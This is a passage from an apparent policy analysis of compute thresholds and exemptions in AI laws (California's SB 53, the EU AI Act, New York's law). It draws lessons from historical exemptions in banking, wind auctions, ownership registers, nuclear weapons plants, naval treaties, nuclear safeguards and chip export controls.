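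Suppose company X trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and an unrelated company, Y, continues the training with another 4 × 10^25. Y used half as much compute as X, so it passes the one-third test. X's model was already above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Both companies therefore have the full EU duties once they release their models in the EU.

California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and neither company reached that by itself, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26. Under SB 53, a model's total includes "the original training run" as well as later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If that covers a run by another company, Y's model is a frontier model. But Y is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" that much compute itself. Y can argue that it used 4 × 10^25 and that X used the rest. If Y is right, the model has no frontier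 developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

The same wording caused the argument over the bank that fine-tunes a licensed model. A court could leave the original developer's compute out of the bank's total because that developer already has duties under SB 53. That reason does not apply to Y, which did a third of the training on a model whose original developer has no such duties. A court might want to decide the two cases differently, but SB 53 sets no minimum share of training that would let it do so.

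Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose such a minimum in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They recommend that American law add the compute from later training to the total once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They also think a statute should take account of the compute that went into any earlier model a developer reuses, even one below the threshold, and of the compute a model uses to produce answers. They wrote before SB 53 became law, and they accept that some of their figures need better experimental evidence.

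The choice between 15 per cent and a third would matter if Y added less compute. If Y added 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to X's model, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. Y's addition would equal 31 per cent of X's compute, so it would count under the 15 per cent rule but fall short of the third needed to make Y a provider in the EU. A bank that fine-tuned the model with 10^23 FLOP would be far below both thresholds.

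California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, instead set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model. Y's 4 × 10^25 FLOP is above that threshold, but X's model was below 10^26 FLOP and so was not a covered model. The bill would have covered Y only if it had applied the fine-tuning threshold to models below 10^26 FLOP too.

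Under any minimum share, several modifications in a row can each fall below the minimum even when their total exceeds it. Suppose Y adds 2.5 × 10^25 to X's model, and a third company, Z, adds 3 × 10^25 to Y's version. Z has used 38 per cent as much compute as X, but only 29 per cent as much as X and Y together. The EU guidelines do not expressly identify which model is the "original" in such a chain. If it is Y's version, neither Y nor Z becomes a provider, although together they have used more than two-thirds as much compute as X. A drafter could avoid this by measuring all later training against the last version whose developer had the full duties.

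### Figures that only the developer has

These rules work best when someone outside the company can check the facts. A landowner with a map can measure the distance between two groups of turbines and challenge the wind developer. Merger officials can demand the contracts behind a deal. But an AI developer's compute total comes from its own records, so a rival that doubted the total would have little evidence for a challenge. California might therefore receive few challenges even if it copied FERC's challenge procedure exactly.

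Ownership can also be hard to check. Shareholder agreements are usually private, and a smaller developer does not have to show California who appoints its directors. The hypothetical laboratory would decide for itself whether the large company controlled it, and the state would probably learn of a mistake only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

Honest developers also have some latitude, because the EU guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 25 days. If the chips average 40 per cent of their rated speed, they perform about 8.5 × 10^24 operations, and at 50 per cent about 1.07 × 10^25. A developer that expected the lower speed could report a total below the threshold in good faith and turn out to be above it. The guidelines deal with this by requiring developers to keep monitoring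 their compute and to notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold.

Y has a harder task, because it needs X's figure as well as its own. In the EU, a high estimate for X helps Y. If Y put X's compute above 1.2 × 10^26, its own 4 × 10^25 would be less than a third of that, and it would not be a provider. In California, if X's compute counts, a low estimate helps Y, because anything below 6 × 10^25 would keep the total under 10^26. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so Y might be able to defend a high figure in the EU and a low one in California.

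The EU guidelines have a fallback if Y can neither obtain nor estimate X's figure. The test becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Y's training used twelve times that. This test is stricter than the one Y would face if it knew the figure. SB 53 has no such fallback, and Y could say it had no way of knowing that the finished model had passed 10^26.

A regulator could check a developer's report against cloud companies' records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these companies already record which type of chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. But each company's records cover only its own customers, so a training run divided between two companies would appear in two sets of records, and a run in the developer's own data centre would appear in none. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable. The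 paper cites an estimate that manufacturers would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to put enough of them into use.

Under SB 53, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. It could start by recommending that anyone who supplies a large model for further training must also supply a signed statement of the compute used to train it. Y would then know its total before it began training, and the state could compare X's statement with what Y reported.

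## What happened when trusted companies and public bodies were exempt?

If a law exempts developers because of who they are, a developer in the exempt group can avoid the compute threshold without splitting up or understating its compute. The developer usually decides for itself whether it belongs to that group. Governments have made similar exemptions in banking, energy, pollution and arms control for organisations that seemed to need less supervision. Some of these exemptions failed badly, and official inquiries then recorded who had admitted the organisations to the exempt group and whether anyone outside was still checking them.

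### The Bank of Boston's exempt list

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so investigators can trace the proceeds of crimes such as drug trafficking. Many honest businesses, such as supermarkets, regularly deposit that much cash, and reports about them are little use, so the Treasury let banks exempt some customers. Each bank kept its own list and had to show it to the Treasury only on request.

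A branch manager at the First National Bank of Boston put relatives of Gennaro Angiulo on the exemption list. Law enforcement officials considered Angiulo the head of New England's most powerful organised crime network. The bank accepted $7.3 million in cash from the family over four years and reported none of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Assail ‘Abysmal’ Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering*. The bank's chairman told senators that this was "an honest mistake".

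In February 1985 the bank pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks, but no court convicted it over the Angiulos' cash. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the bank paid $500,000, then the largest fine on a financial institution for breaking currency law.

Federal examiners visited the bank, like every national bank, at least once a year, but in 1982 those in Massachusetts ignored warnings from other Treasury officials about money laundering. GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agencies responsible for examining banks gave the reporting law low priority, had no detailed procedures for checking compliance, and tended to give the work to less experienced staff. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) reports that Treasury headquarters did not actively oversee these agencies until the bank pleaded guilty.

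Other banks then checked their own exempt lists. Shawmut, also in Boston, found seven foreign banks and 20 domestic customers that should not have been on its list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Bank in Boston Admits Currency Error*. Some of the domestic customers were educational, religious and health organisations, so many of these errors were probably innocent. Nationally, banks filed 68,218 cash reports in January 1985 and more than 270,000 a month a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). The figures don't separate the effect of shorter exempt lists from that of banks reporting transactions they had previously neglected to report.

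The extra reports overwhelmed the tax authority, whose backlog grew from about 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986. It had cleared the backlog by September. Senator Dennis DeConcini had proposed that banks send their exempt lists to the Treasury every three months for approval. William Nickerson, a former Treasury official, objected that the department could not keep up with the reports it already received, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Money Laundering Crimes Act of 1986* (1986).

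The lasting fix came about a decade later. A 1994 law required the Treasury to reduce the number of cash reports, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, rewrote the exemption rules to help meet that goal. Banks could exempt more customers, but they had to tell the government which ones. Costa (2002) explained the system to bankers in *BSA, OFAC, and The USA Patriot Act*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. A bank had to file a notice within 30 days of the first transaction it left unreported. One notice was enough for customers such as other banks and listed companies, but the bank had to file again every two years for ordinary businesses. The Treasury dropped the two-year filing at the end of 2008, but banks still have to review these businesses annually.

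California's revenue test resembles the original Boston list in that a developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to tell the state it is claiming the lighter duties. A yearly notice listing its compute, revenue and affiliates would let the state check the claim, and would take the developer perhaps an hour.

### Citizens' companies in the German wind auctions

The Angiulos should never have been on the list. In Germany's 2017 wind auctions, the problem was the legal definition itself, which almost all the favoured bidders seem to have met.

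Germany had paid fixed rates for wind power, but in 2017 it began awarding support to the lowest bidders in auctions. Energy cooperatives feared that they would lose to large developers and asked to be excused from competitive bidding, as Morris (2017), in *Why no one seems happy with 96% citizen wind power*, recounts. The government refused, but gave "citizens' energy companies" privileges within the auctions:

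| | Citizens' energy company | Other bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution-control permit before bidding | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Time to build after winning | 54 months | 30 months |
| Price received | The highest accepted bid | Its own bid |

The most important privilege was the permit exemption. Obtaining a permit can take years of surveys and applications, and the money spent on them is lost if the bid fails. A large developer can spread that loss over many projects, but a village cooperative with a single project can't. According to *The Crash of a Policy Pilot to Legally Define Community Energy* (2018), the privilege was meant to give small bidders a fair chance and make wind power more acceptable to the public.

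To qualify, a company needed at least ten individuals as voting members. Local residents had to hold a majority of the votes, and no member could hold more than 10 per cent. The definition did not depend on who planned, built or paid for the wind farm. A professional developer could therefore recruit ten residents, form a company with them and run the project under contract.

Companies of this kind won 96 per cent of the volume in the first auction, in May 2017. In the third, they made 98 per cent of the successful bids and won 99.2 per cent of the volume, according to *Results of third onshore wind auction* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. Windtech International's *Community wind in Germany under threat* reports that a single developer had submitted more than a third of the successful projects. IfW Kiel, an economic research institute, concluded that mainly large developers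 had benefited.

The privileges also affected prices, because bidders with four and a half years to build could assume that turbines would become cheaper and so bid less than competitors who had to order soon. The average winning price fell from 5.71 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first auction to 3.82 in the third. IfW Kiel thought that wind farms could hardly make a profit at such prices and recommended penalties for winners that failed to build. The privileges therefore risked delaying the whole wind programme, and companies that had already paid for permits lost business.

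The environment agency had researchers interview winners and others in the industry after the first auction. Their report, *Development and Implementation of a Monitoring System* (Umweltbundesamt, 2019), traces the result to the permit privilege. In the summer of 2017, Parliament voted to suspend the privilege starting in 2018, so developers could still use it in two more auctions. Later legislation also tightened the definition, which now requires at least 50 members, with three-quarters of the votes held by people living near the site.

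New York's university exemption has an intellectual property condition, but it only partly prevents companies from using a university in the same way. The German experience suggests also asking who paid for the training run, who chose the design and who will use the model. If the answer to all three questions is a company, the university's status reveals little about the project.

### The American ownership register

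Criminals can hide money in shell companies, which exist only on paper and need not reveal their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN's register. Beneficial owners are the people who own at least a quarter of a company or substantially control it. The Act exempted 23 categories of organisation, including banks, insurers, public bodies, charities and large operating companies. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) examined what happened to these exemptions.

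The exemption for banks appears to have done little harm. A bank must already give its regulator the names and other details of the people who control it, and the regulator may also demand their credit reports and criminal histories, which the register did not. Investigators can therefore learn at least as much about who controls a bank from its regulator as they could from the register. A company also can't get the exemption just by calling itself a bank, because it needs a licence, and the same regulator examines it regularly after that.

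Other exempt categories have weaker substitutes. Charities file annual returns that name their officers and trustees, but a trustee can be another organisation, so the return may not identify any person in control. Businesses that transmit money must register with FinCEN, but some don't, and criminals have used unregistered ones. Montana does not license money transmitters. GAO found that existing supervision reduced some of these risks. It could not say how often criminals misused the exempt categories, because FinCEN had not yet begun the continuous review of exempt organisations that the Act requires.

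To be exempt as a large operating company, a business had to have more than 20 full-time employees, an office in the United States and more than $5 million a year in receipts. FinCEN officials said that Congress considered such companies less likely to launder money. A shell company has no staff, and it would have to run a payroll to fake 21 employees. The test therefore denies the exemption to the companies the Act was meant to catch. It works in the opposite direction from California's revenue test, exempting larger companies because they are more likely to be real businesses.

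FinCEN's 2022 rule also limited the subsidiary exemption to companies that an exempt parent wholly owned or controlled. Otherwise, someone with something to hide could have avoided the register by taking a partial stake in an exempt company's subsidiary.

In March 2025, Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the Act's reporting requirement. The Act allowed Treasury to add exemptions if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed, and if Treasury decided that the reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. Treasury's 2022 rule would have covered about 32.6 million companies, while the new rule covered about 20,000, or 0.06% as many. Treasury argued that most small businesses are legitimate and that the burden outweighed the benefit, but GAO found no analysis supporting this in the material published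 with the rule.

The exemption is also easy to get. Foreigners can generally own American companies, so an owner who wants to stay off the register can form a company in Wyoming instead of registering a foreign one. Treasury points out that banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts. GAO replies that some transactions don't involve such a bank, and that the states, which register companies, mostly don't ask who their beneficial owners are.

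GAO recommended that Treasury look for ways to fill the gap, but Treasury disagreed. In August 2026, Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small* (2026). A later government could restore the reporting duty, and the law firm Butler Snow says in its briefing *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that this may not be the end of the matter for American companies. But the register would have to start again without the deleted data.

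It is too early to measure the harm from the exemption. GAO describes a launderer who moved about $16.5 million in drug money through companies in Wyoming, but he was under prosecution before the register opened in 2024. Cases like his show why Congress wanted a register, but they aren't evidence of what the exemption has allowed since.

The way the exemption grew is more relevant to AI. Congress wrote a limited list of exemptions and let an agency extend it, and the agency then exempted more than 99 per cent of those covered. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let an official raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds. When Treasury narrowed the federal definition of who must report, New York's own register for one type of company also shrank, because the state had borrowed that definition. A state that defines a "frontier developer" by reference to federal law would run the same risk.

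### Nuclear-weapons plants and Rocky Flats

For decades, the US Department of Energy and its predecessors mostly policed pollution from their contractor-run nuclear weapons plants themselves, partly because of secrecy. The department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plants from the 1976 hazardous waste law, until a federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984.

Outside enforcement was still weak after that. The Justice Department held that one federal agency could not sue another, which left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with little power over the plants. States could inspect the plants, but it was unclear whether they could impose fines. Ohio tried to fine the Energy Department for past violations at Fernald, a uranium-processing plant. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly consented to such fines, according to the Environmental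 Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). Ohio could still get a court order and seek penalties if the Energy Department disobeyed it, but the department risked no fine until someone had caught a violation and gone to court.

Rockwell International ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver for the Department of Energy, making plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. In June 1989, agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous waste and water pollution law and paid $18.5 million. The House had also held hearings on pollution at Fernald and on environmental crimes at the weapons plants (Congressional Research Service, 1990).

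Rockwell's conviction shows that the plants were never wholly outside the law, since contractors could still be prosecuted. But a criminal case needs strong evidence, and investigators had to raid the plant to get it. A routine inspector with the power to impose a modest fine might have acted years earlier. The clean-up of Rocky Flats ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion. Weak enforcement can explain only part of that cost, because some of the worst contamination came from fires and leaking drums in the 1950s and 1960s, when private factories also had few rules to follow.

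Congress responded to the Supreme Court's decision within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous waste law and required the EPA to inspect every federal site that treats, stores or disposes of such waste. According to the EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table*, the EPA also gained the power to issue orders against an agency as it would against anyone else, though the agency may first confer with the EPA's head.

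The repair had limits. According to EPA guidance, the fines could cover even a single violation but did not apply retroactively. The agencies themselves remained safe from criminal penalties. *42 U.S.C. § 6961* also records a three-year delay in fines for storing some waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The weapons plants had a lot of this waste and few ways to treat it, so immediate fines would have punished them for a problem they couldn't fix quickly.

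Weapons work continued at other sites under outside inspection, which weakens the argument that secret work can't have civilian regulators. The case also bears on the claim that a public laboratory will take more care because it has no profit motive. The Department of Energy had no shareholders, but it had production targets, and it supervised both the weapons and the waste. A defence ministry that both trains a large model and reviews its safety would have the same conflict of interest.

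### Warships under 600 tons

Treaties usually have no regulator who can correct a bad exemption, so the countries have to renegotiate it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of warships that the main naval powers could own. Japan, for example, could have 105,500 tons of destroyers. Surface warships of 600 tons or less did not count toward these limits, presumably because the negotiators thought such small ships could not affect the balance between fleets. Governments had to send each other details of most new warships, but not of exempt ones.

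Japan designed a class of ship to fit the exemption. According to Navypedia, an online catalogue of warships, the Chidori class were the first Japanese torpedo boats built to the treaty's 600-ton threshold. Japan planned 20, each with three 127-millimetre guns and four torpedo tubes. That was half as many main guns as a Fubuki-class destroyer had, on about a third of the tonnage. The weight of these weapons above the waterline made the ships unstable.

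In March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm. Only 13 of the 113 crew survived. The navy rebuilt the class with smaller guns, half the torpedo tubes and at least 60 tonnes of ballast, which slowed the ships by about two knots. It cancelled the remaining 16 ships and replaced them with a new design.

The next naval treaty, in 1936, reduced the lower limit to 100 tons. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the text, with the new limit in the definition of auxiliary vessels. But Japan had walked out of the negotiations, so the change did not bind the country that had taken most advantage of the exemption.

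The size limit did not cause the accident by itself. Japan could have built a stable 600-ton ship with fewer guns, but the navy gave up safety for capability. An AI developer just under a compute threshold could face a milder version of this choice, because European guidelines count fine-tuning towards the total, and some fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Cutting that fine-tuning would save very little compute, however, so the developer would do better to shorten the main training run. The European rule that excludes safety tests from the total is sensible because a threshold should not give developers a reason to skip them.

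### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that they are not making any. Two exceptions, one for countries with very little nuclear material and one for submarines, are useful models for an AI exemption.

Since 1974, a country with very little nuclear material has been able to sign a "small quantities protocol". The limits include one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) explains that the protocol suspends most of the detailed provisions of the country's safeguards agreement. For a country with no reactors, this saved both the country and the IAEA pointless work. But under the original text, the country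 did not have to send the agency a first inventory of its material, and the agency had almost no right to inspect. The agency therefore had to accept the country's word that it qualified. A country building a reactor also did not have to give the agency the design until six months before the fuel arrived.

In June 2005 the IAEA's board decided that small quantities protocols were a weakness in the system. It chose to change their standard text rather than end them, according to Arms Control Today. Since that September, the protocol has not been available to countries that have or plan a nuclear facility. Other countries can still sign it, but they must send an inventory, report any decision to build a facility and admit inspectors.

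The board could not impose the new text on countries that had signed the old one. Each of the 76 countries that the IAEA counted with protocols in force in 2005 had to agree to the change. In 2024, 15 countries still had the original version. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could not reach a credible conclusion about whether all the material in those countries was in peaceful use, though it did for the other 175 countries under safeguards. According to the IAEA, between July 2024 and June 2025 five countries changed their protocols and Saudi Arabia, which had been building a research reactor, gave up its protocol.

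No country is known to have built a bomb while covered by one of these protocols, and most of the countries covered had almost nothing to inspect. The exemption has therefore probably done little direct harm, but for two decades the agency has been unable to confirm that.

Safeguards agreements also let a country take nuclear material out of inspection to fuel a naval reactor, because the treaty forbids nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines. The country must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and keep it informed of the amount and composition of the material outside inspection. The agency doesn't approve the military activity or learn secret details about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Canada considered using this provision in the late 1980s but gave up its submarine plans. In the early 2020s, Australia and Brazil opened talks with the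 agency about using it.

The provision is dangerous because submarine fuel can be highly enriched uranium, which is also suitable for bombs, and inspectors can't see it while it is in the submarine. It is still a better template than a blanket exclusion for defence. A ministry could similarly tell a regulator that it had trained an exempt model, and give the FLOP count and the date, without revealing what the model does for the army. It could also accept the ordinary duties if anyone later used the model for civilian work.

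### Entry checks, inspection and expiry

| Exemption | Who decided who qualified | Outside checks on exempt organisations | When it ended for them | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston bank's customers | The bank | Examiners visited but gave the law little attention | No fixed date | Notices to the government under rules of the 1990s |
| German citizens' companies | Bidders, using a definition based on members and votes | Published auction results | Separate for each auction | Permits compulsory from 2018 |
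| Banks, on the ownership register | The regulator that licensed them | Regular examination | On losing their licence | None needed so far |
| All American companies, on the same register | Treasury, for everyone at once | Banks' checks on customers; some state filings | No fixed date | None; permanent since August 2026 |
| Nuclear-weapons plants | Automatic for federal sites | Inspections, but no state fines for past violations | No fixed date | Fines and compulsory inspections from 1992 |
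| Warships under 600 tons | The navy that built them | None | When the treaty ended in 1936 | Limit cut to 100 tons, without Japan |
| Countries with little nuclear material | The IAEA board, relying on the country's word | Almost none under the original text | When the country exceeded the limits | New text in 2005, one country at a time |
| Naval reactor fuel | The country, after an arrangement with the IAEA | None while in use | On return to peaceful use | Unchanged |

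These cases most strongly support outside inspection. The exemption for banks worked because another regulator was already looking at the same people. At the weapons plants, inspectors without the power to fine could not make the department comply. But inspection for some other purpose is not enough. Federal examiners regularly visited the Bank of Boston for years and paid little attention to cash reports. The same could happen at a defence laboratory whose only inspector audits its spending.

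Checking who enters the exempt group would have helped most in Boston, where the police already knew the Angiulos. It would have made little difference in Germany, where the citizens' companies had the right members on paper because developers could easily find ten villagers to join. Entry checks work better when the definition of the exempt group relies on something hard to fake, such as a licence or a payroll.

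There is less evidence for expiry dates. The London treaty had one, but it fell more than two years after the *Tomozuru* capsized. A date can still be useful when nobody can end an exemption without the agreement of those who benefit from it. If the original small quantities protocols had lasted ten years, the IAEA could have offered only the new text as each one expired.

It also mattered how quickly people noticed the problem. The German regulator published each auction's results, so the failure was visible within weeks, and parliament acted the same summer. Ohio could inspect Fernald but had to take the dispute over fines to the Supreme Court, and Congress changed the waste law 16 years after passing it. People outside the Bank of Boston could see its list only if they asked for it.

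Most of these cases are well known because they went wrong. An exemption that causes no trouble rarely leads to a Senate hearing, so these cases can't show how often exemptions fail, though they are better evidence of how they fail.

By these standards, the exemptions in current AI laws vary a good deal. California gives smaller developers lighter duties, which end automatically in the year after their revenue passes $500 million, but they must still report serious incidents. New York's law exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, so the exemption's boundary is clear, but it has no end date and the law provides for no safety inspection of the consortium. The EU's exclusion for research ends when a developer releases its model, but until then the developer alone decides whether its work qualifies.

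### Where AI developers are different

The most encouraging difference is that AI involves far fewer organisations. American banks had thousands of exempt customers, and the ownership register would have covered more than 32 million companies. Nickerson could reasonably object that nobody had time to read the lists. That objection is weak for AI, because even the number of large models projected for 2030 would give a regulator far fewer files than the Treasury had in 1985.

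Inspectors of AI models would have a harder job once they arrived, however. In the 1980s, waste inspectors knew well what a leaking drum looked like and how to test groundwater. Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models are much newer, and an inspector could run all of them and still miss a dangerous capability. A clean report on an exempt AI laboratory would therefore justify less confidence than a clean report on a waste site.

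Evidence about an AI model is also easier to lose. Banks keep records of deposits, and pollution stays in the ground for decades, so investigators could establish years later what had happened. A laboratory that uses a model only in-house might keep few records of what the model did, and might delete the model after training a better one. An exemption that also excuses the laboratory from keeping records could make a later investigation impossible. Requiring exempt developers to keep training logs and test results for several years would cost them little.

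The AI exemptions are often narrower than the historical ones. A smaller Californian developer has more duties than an Angiulo company on the exempt list had. It is more like a country under the revised nuclear protocol, which has to report the main facts but not all the details. The exemptions for universities in New York's law and for military systems in the EU's are closer to the historical ones, because the developers they cover have no duties under those laws.

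The historical repairs came after the harm but still did some good. Banks took later customers off their lists, and the weapons plants' waste stayed on known sites where contractors could dig it up. Someone who steals a model from an exempt laboratory can copy it to other countries within hours, and ending the exemption would not remove those copies.

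## Export controls on computing power that depend on the buyer

American export rules have set different computing limits for different buyers since the 1990s, long before any AI safety law. They are meant to keep fast computers away from foreign armies and weapons laboratories while letting companies sell to foreign banks and universities. A link to the state counts against a buyer under these rules, which are strictest for military buyers, whereas the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. Both kinds of law require someone to establish who an organisation is and whom it works for, which export officials have been trying to do for thirty years.

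### Military and civilian buyers in the 1990s

In January 1996 the US government sorted the world's countries into four tiers. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and there the limit depended on the buyer, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). Exporters needed a government licence to sell a computer of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more to a military or weapons-related buyer, but they could sell a civilian buyer a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without one. MTOPS measure a computer's speed, not the total work it does. A company could therefore sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Russian weather bureau without a licence, but not to a Russian weapons laboratory.

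Exporters decided which limit applied to a buyer. They had to screen their customers for military links and record each sale (GAO, 1998). According to GAO's *Export Controls*, screening was especially difficult in China, where it can be hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one, and the records that reached the government were incomplete.

Two American computer makers broke the rules within a year. One of them, Silicon Graphics, shipped computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the buyer would use them for environmental research. But the US Department of Commerce, which runs the controls, had published a guide to Russian military sites in 1995. It listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and included no civilian products, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear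 Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* (1997).

An IBM subsidiary sold 17 computers worth $2.1 million to Arzamas-16, Russia's other main weapons laboratory, with the help of two Russian companies. The case against IBM developed after Russia's atomic energy minister announced in January 1997 that his country had bought American computers to maintain its nuclear arsenal (Arms Control Today, 1998). A court fined the subsidiary $8.5 million, about four times the value of the sale, according to *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department responsible for these rules. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1 million.

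Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16 were among the best-known weapons sites in Russia, so these sales don't prove that military and civilian buyers can't be told apart. The controls were weak because they let a company hoping to make a sale decide whether it needed permission, much as the Bank of Boston decided which customers to exempt. A civilian institute with a few military contracts would have been much harder to classify.

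The government then published a list of Russian laboratories that included both buyers, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Congress also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a fast computer to a country of concern, so that officials could decide whether the sale needed a licence. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* examined 938 proposed sales to supposedly civilian buyers under this procedure.

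The speed limits soon went out of date. The president revised the controls four times between 1993 and early 2000. Exporters at first had to report sales of computers from 2,000 MTOPS, but by 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked in its guidance for reports on licensed sales only above 190,000 MTOPS. Buyers could also build a high-performance computer by clustering easily available workstations or personal computers, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* points out, so a limit on each machine did little to stop someone who could buy hundreds.

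### The A800 and the H800

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to every buyer in China. The US government had stopped trying to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones for these chips.

Under the new limit, a chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. For the first, BIS multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. NVIDIA's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. The second test was whether the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, as the A100 could. NVIDIA therefore had to lower only one of these figures to sell a chip without a licence.

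Within weeks NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100. Slow links hinder training one model on thousands of chips, because the chips constantly exchange partial results, but engineers can rearrange the work so that the chips exchange less.

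DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation, counting only active parameters. The model still did about as well on many tests as leading American models of the time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the measure in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the rule replaced link speed with "performance density". Density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A800 and H800 were both over the new limit.

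The density test also covers chips that are split into smaller ones. The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If a designer cut it into two equal chips, each would score only 2,496 but would also have half the area, so the density would not change and both would need a licence. A designer could lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but larger chips cost more to make.

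BIS also required prior notification or a licence for less powerful chips below the main limit, starting at a score of 2,400 for the larger ones. NVIDIA redesigned again, and the H20, which it made for China, scored 2,368. The H20 calculated much more slowly than the H100 but had more memory and could read it faster, which suits running models rather than training them. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and that summer the government began granting some licences.

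Since then, American policy has moved from fixed limits towards decisions on each sale. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets BIS consider sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H200, which scores more than three times the 2022 limit. Among other conditions, the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

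### Headquarters and the AI Diffusion Rule

Under the 2023 rule, a seller also needs a licence to supply advanced chips outside China if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as with a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026), so some sellers had apparently been unsure of the requirement, or said they were, for more than two years.

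In its final days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Companies would also have needed a licence to send abroad the weights, or trained parameters, of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, because anyone can already download them, and closed models less powerful than the best open model.

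The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, such as Germany and Japan, faced few restrictions. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries remained under a near-ban, and most other countries had quotas. A company's status depended on where it was located and where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered. A German company could have received chips for a data centre in Germany under an exception for allies, but an Indian company with a data centre also in Germany could not have used that exception.

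Trusted companies could apply for approval to build data centres in the quota countries without a licence for each shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the aim as giving access to those who accepted safety and security conditions. An approved American or allied company could keep at most 25 per cent of its advanced computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7 per cent in any one quota country. If it had a million chips, it could put up to 70,000 in Brazil. Approval therefore depended partly on the company's conduct, unlike SB 53's revenue test, which considers only sales.

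Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that small orders, including those from universities, were exempt too. A customer could buy about 1,700 H100s a year this way. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, these would need about 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations. If the customer bought another 1,700 at the start of each year, this would take about two and a half years. New York's university exemption has no quantity limit.

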